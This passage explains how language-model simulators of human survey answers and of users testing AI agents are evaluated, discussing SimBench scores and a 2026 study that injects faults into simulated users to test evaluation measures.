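If 70% of people choose one answer and 30% another, equal shares have a total variation distance of 0.20 from the human split. A model that predicts 60% and 40% has a distance of 0.10, so it scores 50. (In practice, the denominator is an average over the whole dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people are evenly split.)

SimBench applies this score to each question separately, so a model can't do well just by matching the overall mix across all questions.

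The best score was 40.8, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ten models did worse than a prediction that gives every answer an equal share. These models are well behind current ones, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models of that generation. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions when people mostly agreed but made them worse when people were divided. Models had particular trouble predicting the responses of religious and ideological groups. A campaign that wants to know how one of these groups will respond therefore needs to test the simulator on that group, because the simulator could match the whole population well and still be wrong about the group.

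Some questions about groups also depend on how often answers occur together. Suppose half of voters support a new railway, and the same half support the tax that would pay for it. A simulator that generates the two answers independently would match the distribution of each answer, but only 25% of its simulated voters would support both, instead of 50%. A researcher can detect this error by comparing how often each combination of answers occurs among real and simulated voters, without predicting any particular voter's answers.

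Developers also use simulated users to find out which assistant works best. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) proposed checks at three levels: whether the simulated users rank assistants correctly, whether together they behave like real users, and whether each one keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents. The checks do not require each simulated reply to match a recorded one, because the assistant being tested may have acted differently from the one in the original conversation.

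To test the measures, the researchers introduced ten kinds of fault into simulated users, such as approving broken work or pursuing a different goal. Four earlier sets of measures detected between zero and six of the faults, while the new set detected all ten. The researchers designed the new set to address gaps in the earlier ones, and they counted a fault as detected if any measure in a set reliably fell, which favours sets with more measures. The result is encouraging, but faults chosen by another team would be a stronger test.

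The experiment also gives good evidence for comparing distributions. The researchers set a threshold that accepted only 5% of the groups of simulated users told to approve broken work. At that threshold, a comparison of the mix of user actions accepted all normal groups, while the best earlier measure accepted 26%. But a simulated user who pursues the wrong goal may still behave like a typical user, so finding that fault requires checking the individual conversation.

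Zhou and colleagues compared six simulators using 351 real sessions of people working with AI agents on things like web apps and games. The simulator that ranked the agents most accurately did not produce the users who behaved most like real people, either as a group or individually. Because a more realistic simulator may not rank agents more accurately, a developer who mainly wants to choose between agents should check the ranking directly.
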